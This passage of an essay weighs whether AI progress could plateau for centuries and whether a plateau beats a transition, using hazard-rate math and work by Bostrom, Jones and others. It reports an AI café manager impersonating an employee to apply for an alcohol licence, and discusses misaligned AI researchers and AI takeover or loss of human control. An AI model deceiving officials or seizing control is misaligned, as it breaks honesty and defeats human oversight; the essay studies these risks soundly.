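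Wiblin thinks AGI could still take until the mid-2030s or longer, partly because feedback is scarce on work that a computer can't check and experiments need computing power. He also points out that nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, and that current methods may not produce some essential ability, such as learning from very few examples.

He adds that AI companies have expanded quickly partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and gaming. By around 2030 they will be using so much of the supply that this can't continue, and progress may slow if AI isn't yet automating research.

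Wiblin recorded this in July 2026, and some of his other reasons for caution didn't last long. He was surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, but within months it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He also thought progress at Anthropic had returned to its earlier pace after a single jump, but METR later found a sustained acceleration.

His evidence about messy work suggests jaggedness more than a stall. In an experiment by the company Andon Labs, an AI manager called Mona ran a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also bought 120 eggs, which the café couldn't cook, and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also lose money at first, and newer models may do better.

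The AI Futures Project would agree that a stall is unlikely, but not that slow change is the main alternative. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher with human goals, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Few forecasters make so strong a claim, and the dates depend on an acceleration that has lasted only about a year. But weak links in the economy are not a good reason to dismiss the danger.

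## Could a plateau last for centuries?

Most AI forecasts stop at 2050 or 2100, so we can't use them to judge whether a plateau that lasted until 2100 would continue to 2400. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, looked tens of thousands of years ahead and concluded that a plateau becomes less likely the longer the period we consider.

### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families:

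- In extinction, humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.
- In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers over and over again.
- On a plateau, technology levels off near today's level, or somewhat above it, before it fundamentally changes the human condition.
- In posthumanity, that fundamental change happens. Bostrom's examples include a population above a trillion and a life expectancy above 500 years.

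Each extra century of a plateau is another chance for it to end in extinction or posthumanity. Extinction is permanent, and Bostrom suggests that a posthuman civilisation might become less likely over time to revert to an earlier condition. Recurrent collapse is even harder to sustain than a plateau, because something would have to bring civilisation down every time without ever destroying it completely.

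Bostrom also proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. They might neglect a line of research for a century, but progress elsewhere would eventually make it so easy that even a tiny effort would succeed. Bostrom asks people who doubt that such technologies will arrive whether they mean never, or only not in the next 50 or 200 years.

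The conjecture would be false if some technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it. It also covers only what people *can* do, and Bostrom notes that they may not use every capability they have. The conjecture therefore counts more against plateaus that depend on AI's limits than against those that depend on slow adoption or on laws that reserve work for people.

Bostrom's plateau differs slightly from a plateau world. A society that grew smoothly into posthumanity over 500 years would leave his plateau without a sudden transition. A surveillance state that froze technology would stay on his plateau, but it wouldn't be a plateau world if a small group had taken permanent control.

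### How quickly the odds fall

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a plateau ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the rate h never changes, the chance that a plateau lasts at least t years is e^(−ht).

| Hazard rate per year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 87% | 66% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.25% | 0.005% |

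With a 1% chance of a transition each year, only about 5% of plateaus last 300 years. For a plateau to have even odds of lasting 500 years, the annual chance of a transition has to be about 0.14% (ln 2 ÷ 500). Plateaus can also end in other ways, such as collapse, and these rates add up. Adding a 0.5% annual chance of collapse to the 1% chance of a transition cuts the share that lasts 300 years from 5% to about 1%.

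The probability tree for this century gives a rough idea of plausible annual rates of decisive economic change. Its starting numbers give the world a 52% chance of avoiding such change until 2100, which is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 0.9% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of avoiding it for 300 years would be 7%. In the tree's most and least favourable versions, the chances of avoiding it until 2100 are 62% and 24%, which correspond to 14% and 0.3% over 300 years.

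### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Uncertainty about the hazard rate (the chance each year that a plateau ends) makes a very long plateau much more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose 1,000 worlds start on a plateau, with an average rate of 2% a year. In half of them the rate is 3.9%, perhaps because AI needs only one more good idea. In the other half it is 0.1%, because the remaining problems are extremely hard.

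After 100 years, about 10 of the fragile plateaus and about 450 of the robust ones remain, so the average rate among the survivors has fallen to about 0.2%. After 300 years, 37% of the original plateaus remain, compared with 0.25% if every world had started with a rate of 2%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses a smoother version of this idea to forecast AGI. In a simple case of its formula, the chance of success is 1/N in the first year and falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. If N is 50, the yearly chance of success starts at 2%, and the chance that a plateau lasts t years is roughly 50 ÷ (50 + t).

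| Years | Still going, constant 2% rate | Still going, uncertain rate | Uncertain rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 50% | 1% a year |
| 100 | 14% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 300 | 0.25% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in a billion | 5% | 0.1% |

We can come to expect a plateau to last longer as it continues, even if it doesn't become any more stable. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) gives the example of a radioactive material with an unknown half-life. The longer an atom of it survives, the more reason we have to think the half-life is long, although the atom itself hasn't changed. Similarly, if researchers had tried for 200 years to build AI that could replace people and failed, that would be evidence that the problem is hard. They would probably not be about to stumble on the missing idea.

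This reasoning has limits. Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, and his central estimate in 2021 was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. The median expert on the LEAP panel now gives 80%. The 2% starting rate is only an illustration, and the true rate could be much higher while AI progress is accelerating.

Ord also shows that the effect fades if the hazard rate can't fall below some minimum. Suppose war and political upheaval end 0.5% of plateaus each year however hard the technical problems are, and only the other 1.5 percentage points of the hazard rate are uncertain. Then 4% of plateaus last 300 years instead of 14%, and 0.04% last 1,000 years instead of 5%.

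A cruder rule uses only age. The astrophysicist Richard Gott argued that we are unlikely to be seeing something at the very beginning or end of its life, so it has even odds of lasting at least as long again. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, he predicted it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. The critique *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that Gott's 95% ranges are so wide that anyone could have matched their success. It recommends taking into account any time scales we know about, such as how quickly tastes change if we are predicting the run of a play. For a plateau, these would include how fast computing gets cheaper and how long governments usually last.

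### Why ordinary growth has to end

A plateau at today's growth rate couldn't last forever. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times its current size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

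Energy could run out sooner. Karnofsky cites an estimate that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the whole output of the sun within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

One reader of *This Can't Go On* on the Effective Altruism Forum found the link between GDP and atoms obscure. Others thought that creativity could keep improving life without using more material, an objection Karnofsky took up in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. A better song, for example, doesn't need more material than a worse one. But 8,200 years of 2% growth would double the value of everything about 234 times. Karnofsky grants that we can imagine this, but only if life changed far more than it has in all of history so far. A world that changed that much would no longer be on Bostrom's plateau.

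Another common reply was that a limit thousands of years away doesn't matter now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that such periods are short compared with the billions of years civilisation might have ahead. But the critics are right about a plateau of a few centuries. At 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 380 times as large after 300 years and 20,000 times as large after 500. The world would be very strange by then, but the supply of atoms wouldn't yet limit growth.

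The calculation also doesn't show how ordinary growth ends. Growth could fade into stagnation, speed up until it reached its limits, or stop in a collapse. Karnofsky doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over thousands of years, and one curve fitted to that history implies infinite growth this century. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about which curve to fit. The last 150 years of steady American growth fit a straight line much better, and a calculation based on the number of atoms in the galaxy can't settle which pattern will continue.

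### What could hold a plateau in place?

Physical limits are unlikely to cause a permanent plateau. Bostrom finds nothing in the laws of physics that would rule out posthumanity, and human brains already show that matter can be generally intelligent. Economic limits could stall AI for decades if the next improvement cost more than anyone expected to earn from it, but that improvement would become affordable if computing got cheaper or society got richer.

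Technical difficulty doesn't explain a permanent plateau either if people can split the problem into manageable steps, because they would eventually finish even a thousand hard ones. Bostrom thinks the difficulty would have to come from enormously complex systems that fail completely if anything is wrong, so nobody could build them by trial and error or test the parts separately. Today's AI doesn't look like this, since developers improve it largely by trial and error.

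Bostrom's kind of plateau would also require such barriers to block every other route to posthumanity, including biotechnology. A plateau in AI alone would not require this, but advances in other fields could restart progress in AI, for example if genetic enhancement produced much better researchers.

Lost expertise could make a long stall harder to end. If the most advanced chip factories closed and their engineers retired, the next generation would have to rediscover skills that nobody had written down. AI systems that had stopped improving could still explain some of how the old factories worked, but not the parts missing from their training data.

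Institutions can be another obstacle. Bostrom thinks a plateau could last longer than recurrent collapse because a very stable political system might use surveillance and population control to preserve the status quo. This is probably the longest-lasting version of his plateau, but also the least likely to count as a plateau world, since ordinary people might have no way to change the system. A democracy can also protect established professions and companies, but voters can change its laws.

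Shrinking research is the strongest reason to think a plateau could last many centuries. Suppose the hazard rate, the yearly chance that research ends the plateau, is proportional to research effort, which falls by 1% a year as in the Empty Planet example. All future research then adds up to 100 years at today's level. With a starting hazard rate of 2%, research would never end about 14% (e^−2) of plateaus. If the rate is uncertain, as in Davidson's formula, the share rises to a third (50 ÷ 150).

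The chance that a plateau lasts follows the same mathematics as in *Survival Strategies* (2008), which considers how things such as stored data could last indefinitely. If the yearly risk of ending is constant, the chance of lasting forever is zero, but that chance can be above zero if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough. Bostrom's conjecture doesn't rule out such a plateau, because research would effectively cease.

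### What could break it?

A single country might be able to end a plateau. Suppose each of 20 countries had an independent 0.1% chance per year of restarting progress. The combined chance would be about 2% a year, and only 0.25% of plateaus would last 300 years. If all 20 had the same culture and laws and always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 0.1% a year, and 74% of plateaus would last that long. Real countries copy one another but also compete, so the true figure would be somewhere in between.

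Cheaper computing would let more people try to build AGI. If the price of computing halved every ten years, a training run that cost $10 billion at the start of a plateau would cost about $10 million a century later, which a university could afford. Forecasts can depend heavily on whether they account for growth in computing. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted each calendar year as one attempt, but 15% when he counted attempts by growth in the computing power used.

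Over several centuries, high-fertility groups could also reverse the decline in population, although their descendants might not put much effort into research.

War could end a plateau by advancing AI or by setting it back. Two rivals might spend heavily on military AI and find the improvement that companies had given up on, or they might destroy the factories that AI depends on. Even without fighting, a government that feared falling behind would have a strong reason to keep looking for a breakthrough long after private investors had stopped.

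### Stagnation in history

Some advanced societies have stagnated for centuries. Econlib quotes a review of Johan Norberg's book *Peak Human*, which says that China under the Song dynasty more than doubled its farm output, burned coal to smelt iron and printed cheap books with movable type. By 1200 China had the world's richest economy. The later Ming dynasty ended free movement within the country, and the industrial revolution began in Britain more than 500 years after the Song peak.

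In an article for the IMF (2025), Norberg blames the end of such golden ages largely on vested interests. He argues that political, economic and intellectual elites eventually turn against the openness that made their societies successful, and that pessimism is self-fulfilling. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How Progress Ends*, a summary of a book by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, adds the Dutch Republic and Victorian Britain to the list of technological leaders that lost their lead.

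These examples are weaker evidence for a long worldwide plateau than they first appear. The Dutch and the British fell behind their rivals but went on getting richer. Writers also tend to choose golden ages that ended dramatically, and a single policy or group of elites may not explain several centuries of slow growth. More importantly, these failures were local, so when one society stopped innovating, others could carry on and the first could later copy them. Bostrom likewise notes that every past collapse was local.

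The better precedent is most of human history. For thousands of years, Bostrom writes, technology advanced so slowly that nobody could have noticed the change. Near-stagnation of the whole world is therefore possible. But the world had only about 5 million people 10,000 years ago and 200 million in the year 1, most of them farming or foraging to survive. A plateau today would start with billions of people, universities and AI that can already do some research. Returning the world to its old pace would probably take a very large loss of population or knowledge.

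### MacAskill's thousand years

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill gave one of the few numerical estimates of how long stagnation could last. He put the chance of stagnation (a slowdown in economic growth without a global catastrophe) this century at 35%. If AI plateaus, the economy could still grow at 2% a year and so not stagnate in this sense, but it probably would stagnate if the plateau lasted many centuries.

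MacAskill accepts that a single country could restart progress. He thinks stagnation could still last because the world increasingly shares one culture, which might turn against science, and because a shrinking population would have fewer people who could end the stagnation. Repeated catastrophes could also interrupt recoveries. He points out that even if stagnation had a 90% chance of lasting only a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length would be over a thousand years (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180).

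Eli Lifland, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, disputed both estimates in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022). He put the chance of stagnation this century at 5% and its expected length at 600 years. Much of the disagreement was about AI. Lifland thought transformative AI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and he inferred that MacAskill's figure was about 33%. AI progress since 2022 favours Lifland on this point. They also disagreed about worlds without transformative AI, where Lifland put the chance of stagnation at 25% and MacAskill's numbers implied about 52%.

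Lifland also doubts that the world could stay culturally uniform for thousands of years, especially if stagnation left governments without the technology to enforce uniformity. He expects that if even a few high-fertility cultures survived, they would grow until they dominated. MacAskill anticipates this objection and argues that modern secular culture has already made some of these groups more like everyone else. The decline in fertility among religious American women supports MacAskill, but it covers only a few decades, and over a thousand years a single group that kept its high fertility could be enough to end the uniformity.

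*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* criticizes MacAskill's reliance on two trends, that innovation is getting harder and that fertility falls as countries get richer. There is good evidence for both over the past century, but it is much less certain that they will continue for another ten centuries, because people would have many generations to change how they live and do research.

The thousand-year figure also depends on the least certain part of the estimate. In MacAskill's example, the 10% chance of a ten-thousand-year stagnation contributes 1,000 of the 1,180 years. Ord warns that averages of this kind can depend almost entirely on lengths of time far beyond any evidence. In Asterisk, a reviewer of *What We Owe the Future* made the related complaint that plenty of people seem to have changed the world for a few hundred years, but MacAskill's arguments mostly need effects that last for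 millennia. In MacAskill's example, stagnation would most likely last about two centuries, a length for which history offers at least some comparisons.

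## Would a plateau be better or worse than a transition?

If AI plateaus, people miss the benefits of a successful transition, such as cures, much longer lives, great wealth and perhaps a civilisation that spreads far beyond Earth. They also avoid the extinction or permanent loss of control to AI that a failed transition could bring. Which is better depends on how likely failure is, whose lives count and whether the plateau will ever end.

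### Temporary and permanent plateaus

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how much humanity loses by taking longer to develop advanced technology. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the population would be 10^23, and for every century of delay, about that many people would never live.

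This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed to total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and give future lives the same weight as present ones. With round numbers, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose humanity could use them for one billion.
2. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time.
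3. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would also lose 1% of the future, on average.
4. Lowering that chance by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years.

A 300-year plateau hardly matters on this scale. It would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of survival by just one in three million.

A permanent plateau would be a disaster by the same reasoning. If humanity remained at 10 billion people on Earth forever, its population would be a ten-trillionth of what Bostrom thinks possible, so a total utilitarian would consider this nearly as bad as extinction. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. This category covers any future, including a permanent plateau, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly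 the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

For a total utilitarian, the main drawback of a plateau is the chance that it becomes permanent, and each percentage point of that chance is about as bad as a percentage point of extinction risk. In the earlier example of a plateau with shrinking research, about 14% of plateaus never ended. A plateau like that would be worthwhile only if it made extinction at least 14 percentage points less likely, which it couldn't do if the transition it postponed carried only a 10% risk of extinction.

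Many people would reject the premise because they think a happy life that never begins isn't a loss to anyone. On that view, a permanent plateau with decent living standards would not be a catastrophe, and it should be judged by how it affects people who actually exist.

### The people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people alive now and counts these deaths among the harms of waiting. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

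In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07%, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases people's expected years of life as long as

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any extinction risk below 97%.

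The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would drop to 33%. Slow medical trials would matter much less. If treatments arrived 15 years after the launch, nearly a third of people would die before they could benefit, but the threshold would still be about 96%.

Besides launching AI now or never, people could launch it later, when safety research could have made it less dangerous. Waiting benefits people alive today only while the fall in AI risk saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. This table gives some optimal waiting times in Bostrom's model.

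| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. None of these waits is close to a century, because waiting is pointless when safety progress is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

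Longer waits make sense if people care less about the distant future. With a 3% yearly discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as one today, so very long lives lose most of their appeal. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, discounting at this rate raises the best wait from 14 years to 76. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait drops to 27 years.

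A plateau could also delay AI at the wrong time. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study it. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. In a capability stall, researchers would have only weaker systems to study. Slow diffusion might be closer to what he recommends, because researchers could study very capable AI for years before society depended on it, as long as the companies that owned it were equally cautious.

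Progress in medicine could make waiting for safer AI much less harmful to people alive today. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that other advances will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then do present people no more harm than a wait of under ten years does at today's death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, although it could change his conclusion. A plateau with AI that was very good at biology might bring this about.

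His averages also don't show how people's interests conflict. People who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. Most people would also have no say in whether a company launched a superintelligence, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom doesn't claim that the interests of present people settle the matter, and he warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

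### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A transition could also make people much richer. Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk a society should accept in return. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

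In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has some chance of causing extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption (0.01 × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value a year of life more, and they should stop using AI when that value reaches ten times their yearly consumption.

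With γ at 1, they stop only after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer and having taken a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start, because the expected loss is 12% and the gain is still 10%. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate how sensitive the result is to the annual risk.

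His second model more closely resembles a choice between a transition and a permanent plateau. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI poses a one-time extinction risk at the start, then either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

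| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because it can raise well-being only up to a limit. When γ is 2, infinite consumption makes a year of life only about 17% better than it is in the United States today. The gains from longer lives have no such limit in the model, so they justify far more risk.

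This makes medical progress during a plateau very important. If γ is 2 and medicine doubles lifespans with or without a transition, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 4% for 10% growth, instead of 29%. A plateau in which people kept dying at today's rate would be much harder to defend than one in which medicine gradually cured cancer and dementia.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from AI if lifespans stay the same, but raises it if AI lengthens lives. With a much lower discount rate and γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans don't change and rises from 30% to 91% if they double. The rise is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, the limit is 50%.

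All these figures are based on the assumption that a 10% chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people regard extinction as worse, which would lower the risk they accept.

### When standing still is dangerous

The comparison so far has assumed that a plateau carries no risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption. If existing technology creates any constant risk of catastrophe, a civilisation that stays at the same level forever will eventually suffer one. If the risk is 0.1% a year, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

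Natural disasters are a small part of the risk of human extinction. By one estimate, natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or less than about 0.1% over 1,000 years. The main dangers come from technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which a plateau wouldn't remove.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous range of technology before it can develop better protection, and the risk of catastrophe in that range is 0.2% a year. Faster progress would then mean fewer years in danger.

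| Speed of progress | Years in the dangerous range | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual speed | 200 | 33% |
| Usual speed | 100 | 18% |
| Twice the usual speed | 50 | 10% |

Faster progress could raise the risk of catastrophe this year and still lower the total risk, but only if it leads to safer technology. If every later technology is at least as dangerous as today's, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed.

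Trammell and Aschenbrenner think greater wealth could bring that safety. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and survival more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for protection. Risk could therefore rise at first and then fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth may make each year more dangerous, but people face fewer dangerous years if they become rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner.

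The argument depends on risk coming mainly from the technology people already have. If the danger comes from developing something new, faster progress may only bring that danger forward. Building a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone is as dangerous in 2080 as in 2030 if nobody learns how to make it safer, and never building it avoids the danger. A permanent plateau could then be the safest choice, provided its other risks were small enough.

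Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) set out further conditions in conference slides with the same title. AI has to speed up technology across the board, and governments have to balance safety and consumption nearly optimally. If safety policy improves at a pace that doesn't depend on new technology, faster progress can outrun it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also leave open whether to slow particular kinds of AI. A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, from December 2025, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

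Critics doubt that wealth would bring safety. *Summary*, an account of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports his objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which risk came from consumption. Thorstad thinks the worst risks are more likely to come from new technology, and that being rich wouldn't necessarily lead people to reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a participant worried that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. I think this objection is harder to answer for AI, since rivalry is one of the main reasons countries and companies want to develop it quickly.

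Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing AI development gives existing models more time to cause harm, and reduces the danger of each step to a stronger model only if safety research uses the extra time. In Gan's illustrative scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Putting all computing power into safety research first, and spare computing power after that, lowers the risk to 8% if the research is productive enough. Users lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

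A plateau would allow more time for AI safety research but would not guarantee that the research gets done. If investors lose interest in AI, they may stop funding safety work too. Decades of experience with weaker systems might still help, but only if the lessons apply to stronger ones.

### Three ways to judge the same choice

An example with invented numbers can show how values affect the choice between a transition now, a 100-year plateau followed by a transition, and a permanent plateau. "Catastrophe" here means extinction.

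- A transition now has a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it succeeds, the average person alive today lives another 100 years, and humanity reaches a large and safe future.
- A plateau has a 2% chance of catastrophe per century. The average person alive today lives about another 40 years.
- A transition after the 100-year plateau has only a 4% chance of catastrophe, because people have used the time to make AI safer.

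The temporary plateau therefore gives humanity a 94% chance of reaching the large future (0.98 × 0.96).

| What counts | Transition now | 100-year plateau, then transition | Permanent plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today: average years left | **90** | about 40 | about 40 |
| All future lives equally: chance of the large future | 90% | **94%** | 0% |
| Only avoiding catastrophe: risk over the next 200 years | 10% | 6% | **4%** |

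The best result in each row is in bold, and each view favours a different option.

Present people do best with a transition now unless its risk is above 60% or success gives them fewer than about 44 more years. A shorter plateau would compare better with an immediate transition. If 2.5% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's model, a ten-year plateau that lowered the risk to 4% would give them an average of 84 years. That is less than the 90 years they would get from an immediate transition with a 10% risk, but more than the 80 they would get if the risk were 20%.

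If all future lives count equally, the 100-year plateau is better by four percentage points. That advantage would be cancelled by a chance of more than about 4% that the plateau becomes permanent, or by a risk of catastrophe above about 6% during it.

For someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe, the answer depends on how far ahead they look. The permanent plateau is safest for the first three centuries. After that, its total risk exceeds the 6% risk of the temporary plateau, and after a little more than five centuries it also exceeds the 10% risk of an immediate transition.

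Most people's views are less extreme. Someone with a γ of 2 in Jones's second model would refuse a 10% extinction risk for faster growth alone but accept it if AI also doubled lifespans. Two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to accept it if only one of them expects AI to cure ageing.

### Is a bigger, richer future better?

These comparisons all assume that a successful transition would be good. The benefit of economic growth is the easiest part of that assumption to question. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that richer people within a country tend to be happier, but that a country's average happiness doesn't necessarily rise as it gets richer. Other economists dispute this, and people in richer countries usually report higher life satisfaction. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected very rapid AI progress to make Americans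 richer by 2050 but slightly less satisfied with their lives. If they are right, people might lose much less well-being in a plateau than the difference in income suggests. The benefit of better health is harder to dismiss, because people can't adapt to a cancer that kills them.

Stagnation may also have advantages. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that culture, morals and the art of living could keep improving after an economy stopped growing, perhaps more than before, because people would be less absorbed in getting ahead. A plateau in AI could also give people time to adapt laws and institutions to the technology and to learn skills that would stay useful. The economy may still grow by 2% a year during a plateau, so society could have some of these benefits without the end of growth that Mill described.

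But slower growth can also make people less generous. One way a pause in AI could go wrong, according to Bostrom, is a recession that lowers people's hopes and makes them see the world as a fight over limited resources. The same could happen on a plateau if growth faded, especially in countries that were still poor. People without clean water still need growth, even though those who are already comfortable may find stagnation easy to praise.

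The most serious doubt is whether the large future would be good. A vast civilisation might create enormous numbers of animals or conscious computer programs without caring how they felt. Bostrom assumes that the people in this future would have lives worth living, since a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could probably provide good conditions. But people can already afford to treat farm animals better than they do, and a civilisation able to prevent suffering might likewise choose not to.

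Suppose the worst kind of large future is ten times as bad as a good one is good. If the chance of the bad one were higher than 1 in 11, the expected value of a large future would be negative, and someone who counted all future lives equally would prefer a permanent plateau to a transition. People who give extra weight to suffering would switch at a lower probability. Poverty, disease and factory farming could continue for as long as a plateau lasted, but they would stay on one planet.
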